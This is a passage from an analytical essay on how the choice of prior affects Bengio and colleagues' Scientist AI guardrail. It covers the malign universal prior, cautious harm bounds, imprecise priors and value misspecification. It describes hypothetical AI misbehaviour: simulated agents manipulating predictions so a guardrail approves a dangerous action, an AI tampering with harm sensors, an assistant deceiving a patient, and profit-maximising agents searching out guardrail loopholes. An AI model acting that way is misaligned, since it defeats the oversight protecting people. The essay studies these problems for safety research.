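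This is reasonable if an uneven prior is only a belief. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance treats two outcomes unequally without wanting either. Like the chemist's belief about crystals, the forecast would change with the evidence, whereas someone who wants rain for the garden would still want it if the forecast changed.

We can also distinguish a belief from a preference by changing the consequences while keeping the evidence fixed. If we learn that the scanner would save more lives at South, a preference might change, but a belief about a lottery should not. A fixed prior behaves like a belief on this test too, because the finished system never revises it based on what its answers will cause.

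The designer may fail the same test. Suppose two laboratories each build a Predictor whose prior gives an 80% chance that the head of research believed the false drug report she signed. The first took the figure from a survey of similar cases. The second chose it because its owner has shares in her company, and would have chosen 20% if the owner had held shares in a competitor instead. Yet the two Predictors are identical, and no evidence will ever distinguish the theory that she believed the report from the theory that she didn't. Neither Predictor has a goal, but the second serves its owner's goal as effectively as if it had that goal itself.

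Whether a prior is neutral therefore depends on how people choose it, which inspecting the formula may not reveal. Bengio and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they ask for a neutral "target-construction process". Auditors could apply the idea of relabelling to the prior itself by swapping two companies' names throughout the description language and checking that comparable accusations against each take the same number of bits. This would expose ten bits added to protect one company, but not a prior that makes all companies look too honest.

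An uneven prior also weakens a safeguard against hidden goals. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it, and they designed Scientist AI to have no memory between queries. Without memory, the system should have difficulty coordinating its answers to bring about an outcome. But every answer depends on the same prior. If the prior makes one kind of accident look improbable, thousands of separate answers will all err in the same direction without any coordination.

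Such a system could look purposeful by the behavioural standard in the 2026 paper. Bengio and colleagues write that intention can be recognised when a system reliably produces a result that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. The walk held near 5 meets this standard. By the symmetry standard, the system has no preference if the prior already predicted those forecasts. The symmetry standard is useful for checking that training has not added a goal, but people affected by the predictions have more reason to care about where z ends up.

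### Agents inside short programs

A prior can have a bias that its designers did not put there. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal simplicity prior could give weight to the aims of agents nobody meant to include. Mark Xu expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

Solomonoff's prior gives a high weight to short programs, and a short program can simulate an entire universe, because simple laws take few bits to write down however much happens under them. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. The program must also specify which part of its universe to output, such as one cell read at regular intervals.

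If the simulated universe is hospitable, it may eventually contain agents with preferences. Influence is useful for almost any aim, so over time such agents would tend to control more of their universe, perhaps including the part that the program prints. If they worked out that people elsewhere make decisions by averaging over programs like the one simulating their universe, they could make the output match those people's data exactly until an important decision, and then change it to suit themselves.

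"Response to 'What does the universal prior actually look like?'" quotes a story about how agents might prepare to influence predictions made with a universal prior. They would run many historical simulations to learn which civilisations use such a prior, what decisions those civilisations face and how those civilisations connect their prediction method to their sensors. The agents would then look for outputs they could influence with few resources.

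Such a program competes with an honest theory of our universe, which has to describe our physical laws and also specify which sensor produced the data. Suppose the honest theory takes 500 bits and the manipulative program takes 490. Both fit all the data so far, so the manipulative program gets 1,024 times as much weight. If the honest theory gives some action a 50% chance of catastrophe and the manipulative program gives it none, the weighted average risk is about 0.05%, and a guardrail with a 1% threshold approves the action. If the manipulative program takes 510 bits instead, the average is almost 50%. Nobody knows the actual lengths, and which one is shorter could depend on the choice of language.

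In 2025, Bengio and colleagues answered Christiano with the two penalties on hidden agendas described earlier, one for extra length and one for extra computation. The length penalty applies when someone writes an agent into an honest theory. It does not address Xu's version, in which simple laws produce the agents, so the program never has to describe them.

The computation penalty is more persuasive for any system that people could build. No network can simulate a universe long enough to produce a civilisation, so a real Predictor would give such theories little weight. But Scientist AI is supposed to become safer as more computing power brings it closer to the posterior. If the ideal posterior were manipulative, getting closer to it would be a disadvantage, so the limits of present computers can't support the long-run safety argument.

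In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also point out that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one, just as a detective can predict a thief without stealing. If a malicious agent became the leading explanation of the data, people could discover it by asking the system for its explanations. The guardrail would also become more cautious, because a theory containing a malicious agent should give a high probability to the harm the agent causes. Finally, training would penalise a malicious process hidden in the network's weights, because that process would depart from the posterior.

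These replies work well for malicious agents in our own world, such as a hacker whose plans explain some strange network traffic. They work less well for Christiano's agents, who do their damage through the prediction itself. A manipulative program would give the dangerous action a low probability of harm just when it mattered, so the guardrail would allow the action. Asking for explanations might still help if the system put the theory into words, since "a civilisation in another universe is producing our data" would alarm any reader.

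Other objections concern the argument's basic assumptions. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* notes that nobody can compute the universal prior, so strictly speaking, agents inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. This is a good objection to the argument taken literally, but real users would rely on a computable approximation, which such agents might be able to study. Critics also doubt that the agents could find out which part of their universe the program prints. If they have no idea, their attempts to control it would work little better than chance.

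Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, moved some way towards accepting the argument. Solomonoff's method does not account for the possibility that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, although anything that makes inferences about our universe is presumably part of that universe. Wyeth considers this a mistake in the prior that might make it vulnerable to attack, but still has many doubts about whether the argument works. Scientist AI avoids part of the mistake because its models include variables for the predictions it releases and their effects.

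It doesn't exclude manipulative programs, though, because its causal models are programs and each must have a nonzero prior. Changing the length penalty might not help either. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that the reference to Solomonoff is unnecessary and that a more general argument can replace the original one.

Designers could give such theories a much lower prior. But doing so because the theories would manipulate the guardrail would mean choosing the prior for its consequences, which the neutrality requirement forbids. To meet the requirement, designers would have to argue that the theories are improbable, regardless of how they would affect anyone who took them seriously.

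## Can caution remove the dependence on a single prior?

A guardrail that averages over theories can approve a dangerous action because its prior gives too little weight to the theory that predicts the danger. It could instead block an action whenever any plausible theory predicts serious harm. The theory's exact weight would then matter much less, as long as it was high enough for the theory to count as plausible.

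Bengio and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this rule in their 2025 conference paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous may overrule that member, but if the committee adopts the highest risk that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk.

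Suppose the head of research, who signed a false report about one drug, now vouches for the safety of a second drug, and an AI system proposes giving it to patients. The risk of serious harm is 0.1% if she believed the false report and 30% if she knew it was false. The laboratory that gives an 80% chance to her having believed it calculates an average risk of about 6%, and the laboratory that gives a 20% chance calculates 24%. With a threshold of 10%, the first laboratory's guardrail approves the action and the second's blocks it. If both guardrails instead use the risk under the more alarming theory, that she knew the report was false, both use 30% and block the action. Even a laboratory whose prior penalises that theory by ten bits would use 30%, although its average risk is only 0.13%.

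If the guardrail used every conceivable theory, it would block every action, because for any action some theory predicts disaster. The set of theories it uses has to leave out most of them but include the true one.

### Why the true theory keeps some of its weight

Misleading evidence can lower the posterior of the true theory, but it is unlikely to lower it by a large factor. The proof follows the inverse of that posterior:

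w = 1 / P(true theory | data)

Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and let m(z) be the average probability that all the theories give it, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by p(z) / m(z), so it multiplies w by m(z) / p(z). Observations actually turn up with probability p(z), so the expected new value of w is

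sum over z of p(z) × w × m(z) / p(z) = w × (sum over z of m(z)) ≤ w

The p(z) cancels, and the m(z) add up to at most one because the sum covers only observations that are possible under the true theory. The expected next value of w is therefore never above its present value, which makes w a supermartingale.

For example, suppose a drug helps 70% of patients, and under the only rival theory it would help 30%. Each theory starts with a probability of 0.5, so w is 2. If the first patient improves, the true theory's probability rises to 0.7 and w falls to 1.43. If not, that probability drops to 0.3 and w rises to 3.33. The patient has a 0.7 probability of improving, so the average w after the first result is 0.7 × 1.43 + 0.3 × 3.33, which is still 2.

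Bengio and colleagues explain the next step by imagining that w is the price of a share. The expected price never rises, so nobody can make money on average by holding the share. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold, an investor could buy at the start, sell when it got there, and make a profit on average. The chance is therefore at most 1%. The price starts at 1 / P(true theory), and a hundredfold rise means that the posterior has fallen to a hundredth of the prior. In general, for any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that

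P(true theory | data) ≥ δ × P(true theory) at every moment, however long the data continue

This result, an application of Ville's inequality, doesn't require the observations to be independent. That matters for a guardrail, because an AI system's actions affect its later observations. The result also holds when different theories predict exactly the same data, so that no evidence can show which one is true.

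The limit can't be much tighter in general. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and gives the first observation a probability of 1%, while its only rival gives that observation a probability of 100%. If the observation occurs, the true theory's probability falls from 1% to about 0.01%. If the two theories make the same predictions from then on, it stays there forever.

### From a floor to a bound on harm

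The guardrail now lists the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything above it. The combined posterior never exceeds one, so any theory with a posterior of at least α qualifies. If the designers choose an α below δ × P(true theory), the true theory therefore stays on the plausible list at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ. When it is on the list,

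true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm that any theory on the list predicts

If a guardrail blocks every action for which the right-hand side exceeds, say, 1%, then every action it approves has a true risk of at most 1%, unless the bound fails, which happens with probability at most δ.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for independent observations from an unchanging source. They choose the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once there are enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so any theory chosen over it must predict at least as much harm. But nobody can tell when there are enough data, and the proof assumes that no two theories make the same predictions.

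The plausible list helps when two theories differ over what a sensor's records mean. Under one, the sensor reports harm because harm occurred, while under the other, "harm" just means that the sensor reported it. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, so their odds stay at the prior odds. If an AI system tampers with the sensor, the data start to favour the wrong theory. But before the tampering, a small enough α will very probably keep both theories on the list. If the true theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

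### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random selection from ten features, and its average payout is the number of its features that also appear on a hidden list. The ten features allow 1,024 possible lists. Each list is a theory, and the simulated player starts by giving them all equal probability. Each payout also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a payout exceeds the average payout expected from the best arm, the machine explodes and the game ends, so pulling the most profitable arm makes the machine explode roughly half the time.

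The player chooses among the arms at random but favours those it expects to give high rewards. A game lasts at most 25 pulls. Each guardrail forbids a pull if it estimates the chance of an explosion at more than C, and the game also ends if the guardrail forbids every arm. The results are averages over 10,000 games.

The cheating guardrail, which used the true theory, had almost no explosions when the risk limit C was small, but many when C was 10%. A 10% risk on each of 25 pulls adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion, so a limit that seems cautious for one action can allow a high risk over a whole game. The guardrail that averaged over theories had no explosions at small values of C but many at larger values, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

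The results for the plausible list depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the list was long and the guardrail forbade almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail forbade little and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than simple averaging. The rule for independent observations was about as restrictive as the plausible list with a low α, even though its assumptions didn't hold.

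With 1,024 equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005 (0.05 / 1,024), and an α above 0.001 gives no guarantee. In a separate test without a guardrail, the researchers checked how often the list's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For large α, this happened much more often than the theorem promised, but mostly on the safer pulls. For pulls with a 50% chance of an explosion, the estimate was usually too low.

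The experiment shows the drawback of caution more clearly than its benefit. The computer picked the hidden list with exactly the probabilities in the player's prior, which is the best case for averaging. The plausible list should help most when the prior is poor, which the experiment didn't test.

### What remains of the prior

The condition on α still depends on the true theory's prior, which nobody knows because nobody knows which theory is true. If that prior is 2^−20 and δ is 0.01, α has to be below 0.01 × 2^−20, or about 10^−8. Any theory with a posterior of one in 100 million can then block an action by itself. If a theory with a posterior of one in ten million predicts that answering a question about aspirin will cause a catastrophe, the guardrail blocks the answer. If the guardrail averaged the risk across theories instead, this theory would add only 0.00001 percentage points.

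Twenty bits is also very short, about the length of three typed letters. Keeping a true theory of 1,000 bits on the list would require an α of about 10^−303. With α that small, almost any action would look catastrophic under at least one theory on the list.

Designers could instead fix α first, at 10^−8. With the same δ, the guarantee then covers true theories with priors above one in a million, which means descriptions of up to just under 20 bits. If the true theory takes 15 bits in one description language and 25 in another, the guarantee holds for a laboratory that uses the first language but not for one that uses the second, and neither laboratory can tell whether it has the guarantee.

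The results in Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* assume "a sufficiently broad prior". A broader prior is more likely to include the true theory, but it also spreads the probability more thinly. If the prior gives equal weight to a million theories, α has to be a thousand times smaller than if it gives equal weight to a thousand. Caution gives no protection if the true theory has a prior of zero, because that theory's posterior stays at zero whatever the data.

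These numbers are what the theorem requires to guard against data that happen to be misleading. When the data are informative, the true theory's posterior will usually be far above δ times its prior, so a larger α would work. But if the data have no bearing on a question, the true theory's posterior stays near its prior, and a guardrail with a larger α may drop the theory.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest using a mentor to show that some actions are harmless. Suppose a false theory has a posterior of one in 10,000 and gives an action a 50% chance of visible harm. After 14 harmless demonstrations, the theory's posterior drops below an α of 10^−8. If the chance is 2%, this takes about 456 demonstrations. A mentor could feasibly demonstrate answering questions about aspirin that many times, but nobody would demonstrate an action that might kill millions.

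### Finding the theory that should cause alarm

The guardrail also has to find the alarming theories. If it samples theories in proportion to their posteriors, one with a posterior of one in a million turns up about once in a million draws. In 2024, Bengio proposed sampling theories as if the action were known to cause harm. If the average risk of the action is 0.01% and harm is certain under the one-in-a-million theory, that theory accounts for 1% of the risk and should turn up about once in 100 draws.

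This works only if the network already gives the theory roughly the right weight. If the network wrongly includes an alarming theory, the guardrail merely becomes too cautious, but sampling from the network won't reveal a theory that is missing from it. Bengio therefore wants a second, more exploratory hypothesis generator to look for missing theories.

The guardrail in the 2026 design for Scientist AI uses averages instead. Bengio and colleagues suggest a conservative threshold to allow for errors in the Predictor's estimates. Averages are much easier to compute, but under them the two laboratories would again disagree about the second drug.

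Their 2026 theorem also measures danger with the posterior, whereas the bound from the plausible list applies to the risk under the true theory. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a third standard, averaging an AI agent's performance over its designer's uncertainty about the world and about how to specify the designer's preferences, rather than over the agent's own uncertainty.

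### Is the guarantee circular?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a set of notes from July 2026, objects to the bound on the grounds that checking whether the true theory has a positive prior amounts to checking whether the system's model of the world is adequate, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish. It adds that the guarantee fails completely if the true theory's prior is zero. (The discussion site LessWrong automatically rejected the notes under its ban on text written with language models.)

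The true theory only has to be somewhere in the class, and designers can arrange that without knowing which theory it is, so the charge of circularity is overstated. For example, a prior over all computer programs includes every computable theory. But the true theory's prior may be tiny, which makes the list of plausible theories too long to be useful. In practice, this is a more common problem than a prior of zero.

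An approximately true theory can also preserve part of the guarantee. Suppose that no sequence of observations is more than K times as probable under the truth as under some theory in the class. Then the chance that this theory's posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most K × δ. If the theory's predictions are within 1% of the truth at each step, K is about 2.7 after 100 observations, so a 1% limit on the chance of failure rises to 2.7%. After 1,000 observations K can reach 21,000, which puts the limit above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. The theory must also be roughly right about harm.

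Many AI safety researchers would object instead that the hard part is building a system that can calculate these posteriors and work out what each theory implies about harm. A co-author of the paper by Bengio and colleagues raised this objection himself when he introduced the paper online, and agreed with it. He said the aim was "a safety case involving proofs", which is less than a formal proof of safety. On that reading, the theorem is useful because it identifies what else the safety case needs: a good approximation to the posterior, and some reason to think that the true theory's prior isn't too small.

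### Using several priors at once

The plausible list still starts from one prior. Statisticians working on robust Bayesian methods or imprecise probability instead use a set of priors, update each one by Bayes' rule, and report the range of posteriors. Bengio and colleagues cited such work in 2025 when they left open whether the ordinary Bayesian method is agnostic enough.

For the drug, suppose the set contains every prior from 10% to 50%. If a team reports favourably on 80% of drugs that work and 20% of drugs that don't, one favourable report gives posteriors from 31% to 80%. The table also shows the posteriors after five favourable reports from independent teams with the same reporting rates.

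| Priors in the set | After one report | After five reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 31% to 80% | 99.1% to 99.9% |
| 1% to 99% | 4% to 99.7% | 91% to 99.999% |
| Everything between 0 and 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

A moderate set of priors narrows quickly when the evidence is good, but a set that contains every prior never narrows, because it always includes one extreme enough to outweigh the evidence. And if no evidence bears on what the head of research knew, a range of 20% to 80% doesn't narrow either. Reporting that range is more candid than reporting 20% or 80% alone, but it doesn't determine what the guardrail should do.

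Researchers in other fields already report the cautious end of such a range. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) covers scholars who test explanations of events against documents. Suppose a historian's theory predicts that more than half of the relevant documents will support it, a rival theory predicts that fewer than half will, and eight out of ten do. If the historian spreads each theory's probability evenly over the shares it allows, the documents favour the historian's theory by about 30 to 1. If a defender of the rival theory may choose how to spread that theory's probability, the best choice is to put it all on a share of almost exactly half, which lowers the ratio to 4 to 1. The historian can safely report the lower ratio, but it still depends on how the historian spreads the probability for their own theory.

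The worst prior also depends on the question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates the lowest probability, over a set of priors, that a program will handle its next demands without failing. The prior that gives the lowest probability differs from one prediction to another, even for the same program. Designers therefore can't train a network on one "cautious" prior and expect cautious answers to every question.

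### What refusing costs

In the drug example, the worst prior in the set for prescribing is 10%, which leaves a 69% chance that the drug is useless. The worst prior for withholding is 50%, which leaves an 80% chance that patients go without a drug that works. A hospital that worries only about useless prescriptions uses the 10% prior, which gives the drug a 31% chance of working, and withholds it. A hospital that counts both mistakes as equally bad and wants the smaller worst-case expected loss prescribes the drug, because 0.69 is less than 0.80. Both policies are cautious, and they use the same priors and the same report.

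The 2026 guardrail measures the harm that an answer adds compared with giving no answer. Bengio and colleagues say this comparison assumes that withholding an answer is safe, and that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Silence is risky, for example, when a doctor asks about a drug interaction in an emergency.

Deciding how much worse one mistake is than the other is openly a value judgement. So are the choices of C, the threshold for acceptable risk, and δ, the chance of failure that people will tolerate. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe their limit on the total added risk as "normatively specified". The cutoff α is harder to classify because it combines δ with a guess about the true theory's prior. Two designers who disagree about α may disagree about how much risk is tolerable, or about how many bits it takes to write down the true theory.

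The set of priors is supposed to reflect only what reasonable people could believe before seeing the data, but a designer can also choose it to get a particular decision. If the designer adds an analyst with a 1% prior, the worst-case expected loss from prescribing rises from 0.69 to 0.96, and the hospital that counted both mistakes equally now withholds the drug. The designer may have added that analyst because similar drugs nearly always fail, or because they wanted the drug withheld.

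## Is choosing a prior as hard as specifying human values?

A designer who adds a pessimistic prior because they want a drug withheld is hiding a value judgement inside an estimate of fact. Scientist AI's designers are supposed to make value judgements openly, when they describe the harm that the guardrail should prevent, but that description needs a prior of its own.

### Naming the harm

The 2026 theorem by Bengio and colleagues holds for any harmful event H that is either true or false. In one of their examples, H occurs if the system "meaningfully" weakens people's power to inspect it, retrain it or turn it off. In another, H occurs if the system has concentrated economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond a specified threshold. Somebody has to decide what "meaningfully" means and where to set the threshold.

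They call the choice of H a very difficult normative question and leave it open, but add that an H able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. Optimisation pressure arises when a capable system searches for the actions that score best under a rule, including actions that satisfy the rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

They answer that H can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. The Predictor learns to estimate the probability of H as it does for any other statement, and it isn't trained to prevent H. A poor choice of H therefore can't give the Predictor a bad goal, but it can make the guardrail approve actions it should block.

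Designers can't let H be "something morally wrong happens", because the data contain moral claims only as communication acts. Bengio and colleagues say that representing them this way avoids taking sides in the philosophical dispute over whether moral claims can be true or false. But their accuracy guarantees then cover only statements with a definite truth value, so designers have to describe harm in statements that are true or false, and the system has to work out what the description means.

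### Two readings of one word

Suppose a hospital's guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of "harming a patient". An AI assistant proposes telling an anxious patient that her treatment is certain to work, so that she completes the course. On a narrow reading, harm means damage to her health, and the risk is 1%. On a broad reading, deceiving her about her treatment is also a harm, and the risk is 95%, since she might not believe the assistant. The guardrail's estimate is

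P(harm) = P(narrow) × 0.01 + P(broad) × 0.95

If the broad reading has a probability of 10%, the estimate is 10.4% and the guardrail blocks the message. If the probability is 1%, the estimate is 1.9% and the message goes out. The verdict changes when the probability of the broad reading is about 4.3%, without any disagreement about the medical facts.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when a description of harm has several readings, the system's answers move away from 0 and 1, so it will probably reject the request. This holds when each reading has substantial weight, because guardrail thresholds are low. But if the broad reading has a weight of 1%, the answer stays close to zero. The 2026 paper's definition of an accurate Predictor includes "semantic coverage", which means the Predictor doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data rule it out. The definition doesn't specify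 how small a weight counts as excluding it.

Data can help here if it includes cases on which the two readings disagree. Suppose the hospital's ethics committee has judged 200 past cases, all involving injuries. Both readings give the same verdict on every case, so the records don't change the prior weights. Now the committee judges a case in which staff deceived a patient whose health didn't suffer, and it calls this harmful. If the committee's verdicts match what it means by "harmful" 95% of the time, the odds in favour of the broad reading rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. A weight of 10% becomes 68% and a weight of 1% becomes 16%, either of which is enough to block the message.

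This is much better than the case of the head of research, where no document could ever help, because people can create evidence about what they mean by answering a question. But this only works if the committee agrees. If its members split evenly over the deceived patient, they have no single meaning for the system to discover, and choosing the weights is a lot like deciding whose view counts.

### Wants that behaviour can't reveal

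Instead of defining what people want, designers might have the system learn it from what people do. Bengio said in his interview that we have no ground truth about what people actually want, only communication acts. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't make up for the missing ground truth.

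They assume that an observer already knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split the policy into two parts. A reward function scores how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if

planner(reward function) = policy

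Take a woman who smokes every day and says that she wants to stop. Most people would say that she wants to stop and finds it hard. But at least three other pairs fit everything she does and says:

- She values doing exactly what she does, including saying that she wants to stop, and her planner picks the action she values most.
- She dislikes doing exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the action she values least.
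- She values nothing, and her planner would produce this behaviour whatever the reward function was.

Every possible reward function fits her if we choose the planner to match. Watching her for longer can't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann build on an earlier theorem about how badly an AI could serve her without knowing which reward function is hers. Whatever the AI does on her behalf, there is some reward function by which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

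So far this resembles the no-free-lunch argument about learning, but the usual remedy, a simplicity prior, fails here because the three odd pairs are about as short as any pair that fits can be. Any such pair must contain enough information to produce the policy, and each of these three is little more than the policy plus a few instructions.

A sensible pair also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes, and how large those mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to record the strength of this bias for different goods and different people, and do the same for every other bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from this that sensible pairs are longer, but they don't prove it.

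Suppose an odd pair takes 50 more bits to describe than the policy, and the sensible pair takes 500 more. A description-length prior then makes the odd pair 2^450 times as probable as the sensible one, and nothing the woman does will change those odds.

They do prove a result about reversed pairs. Reversing the reward function in the sensible pair makes it value whatever she really dislikes, and reversing the planner makes it aim for the lowest score. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the description grows only by the length of two minus signs. If the minus signs take ten bits, the sensible pair is 1,024 times as probable as its opposite, and observing more of her behaviour will never raise that ratio because both pairs predict the same behaviour. An AI that adopted the opposite pair would work to give her what she least wants. The ten agreeing sources posed the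 same kind of problem, because they could all have been wrong together.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that both results depend on the description language. The results hold for languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take few bits. Someone could design a language that describes the sensible pair in a single bit, but they would already have to know which pair that was.

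People do judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, though, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and which people can't have learned from observation alone. An example would be the assumption that people who keep saying they want to stop usually mean it. Designers therefore have to put more than a preference for simplicity into the prior for questions about what people want.

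Armstrong and Mindermann saw promise in an early attempt that starts by assuming people are roughly rational and then adjusts the planner to fit their systematic errors. Nearly a decade later, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, still cite the result as showing that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Scientist AI has more evidence than behaviour in the narrow sense, because its hidden variables are statements such as "she wants to stop smoking", and its data include many remarks in which people explain themselves and each other. These remarks are good evidence if the prior treats them as mostly right, an assumption nearly everybody would accept for ordinary wants, so the problem is much milder in practice. The assumption helps less with addiction, where a patient, her doctor and her family may disagree about which of her wants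 are really hers.

### How a small error in a goal grows

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that an AI's computing power could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an omission from an AI's goal is amplified in this way. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The AI is given a proxy, a goal that includes only some of these attributes, and pursues it as far as it can.

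A made-up hospital illustrates the result. It has 10 million dollars to divide between treatment, t, and reserves, r, and the true value of a division is

U = −e^(−t) − e^(−r)

More money always helps, but each extra million helps less than the last. The hospital starts with 5 million in each, and its managers tell an AI to maximise treatment. The outcome depends on how much the AI can borrow.

| Situation | Treatment | Reserves | True value |
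|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | −0.01 |
| No borrowing | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Borrowing up to 5 million | 15 | −5 | −148 |
| Borrowing up to 10 million | 20 | −10 | −22,026 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. This isn't always harmful. If the true value were t + r, it would be 10 million in every row and the hospital would lose nothing. Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually makes people as badly off as you like. The first condition is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. The second is that some missing attribute can fall low enough. Diminishing returns, as in the hospital, are a typical reason the first condition holds.

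The damage can also come late. Their example is a website whose goals are advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, diverse content and the well-being of its community. Pursuing a proxy that includes any two of these goals eventually leaves the website worse off than at the start. If the two are revenue and engagement, the website does better overall at first, so early success doesn't show that the proxy is good enough.

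They also describe two remedies. The AI can hold the missing attributes constant, although that is hard if nobody has listed them. Or people can replace the proxy at regular intervals with one that covers whatever matters most at the time. The second remedy works if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing the proxy. Combining the two leads to the best possible state.

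According to Cross and colleagues, Neth objected in a 2026 review that this model considers only proxies that leave out attributes. A proxy could instead include every attribute but simplify how they combine. Cross and colleagues therefore studied AI systems whose objectives include all the right attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. For example, a restaurant's AI might have an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet it may still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. More generally, if people think badly of even one outcome where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse, some proxy with all the right attributes will drive the world to that outcome.

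*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an even smaller error. Its proxy slightly rewards something that is useful only as a step towards the real goal, and the policy that maximises the proxy never moves on from that step.

These theorems show that disastrous proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that they don't show how likely training is to produce one. Calculating that likelihood would require a prior over the proxies, so the danger of misspecifying values is hard to estimate without first choosing a prior. A simplicity prior seems natural to them, but they point out that the choice of universal machine can make the probability of any given proxy as large or as small as you like.

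### How an error in a prior behaves

An error in a prior doesn't grow in this way. If the prior odds are wrong by a factor of ten, so are the posterior odds, and more data or computing power doesn't enlarge the factor. For forecasts that people can check, the log-loss bound also limits the total extra loss from a poor prior. For facts that nobody can check, the factor never shrinks, and it can start at any size, since a designer could penalize a concealed motive by ten bits or by a thousand.

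The problem is worse when an AI agent chooses its actions knowing what the guardrail will allow. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 plans, and the guardrail blocks any plan with an estimated risk above 1%. For 990 plans, the guardrail correctly estimates the risk at 0.1%. The other ten are disastrous if a certain theory is true and harmless otherwise. A sound prior would give that theory a probability of 30%, but a ten-bit penalty has cut it to about 0.04%, so the guardrail approves those plans too.

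If the agent picked a plan at random, the average risk would be about 0.4%. But if the ten dangerous plans are also the most profitable, an agent that maximises profit will choose one of them, and the risk is 30%. The error in the prior is the same size in both cases, but the agent's search turns a small chance of encountering it into a certainty, much as the hospital's AI searched out the attribute nobody had mentioned.

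Cross and colleagues suggest limiting the search itself, for example with a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the very best. An agent that picked at random from the most profitable tenth of the plans would run a risk of about 3%. This protects against errors in both values and priors, but gives up some profit.

In his interview, Bengio agreed that an agent trained separately to get past a guardrail could find a loophole. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, in one network that estimates how reliable its own answers are, and keeping the agent away from questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. This should help where the network has failed to match the posterior. It doesn't help when the posterior itself comes from a poor prior, because a network that reports 0.04% then matches the posterior it was trained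 to estimate.

### Do people agree more about priors?

If informed people settled on the same priors after hearing each other's reasons, choosing a prior would be a much more technical job than specifying values. The best test of this so far concerns AI itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that revealed large disagreements between experts and generalist forecasters over risks to humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the institute's follow-up, a structured exchange in April and May 2023 between 22 people who already disagreed about AI. The exchange exposed them to a great deal of new information and opposing argument.

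The two groups remained far apart. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with outstanding forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 208, or 7.7 bits. Switching between two ordinary programming languages can change the length of a description by far more than that. Details of the language that neither group has any opinion about would therefore determine whether an estimate fell above a guardrail's 1% threshold, as the concerned group's does, or below it, as the sceptics' does.

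The gap may not come entirely from priors, since people can also disagree about what the evidence implies. Part of it seems to be about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Waiting will settle a dispute about timing, but too late to be useful. The institute chose its participants because they disagreed, so its figures are weak evidence of how common such gaps are. AI has advanced a lot since 2023, and either group may have changed its mind.

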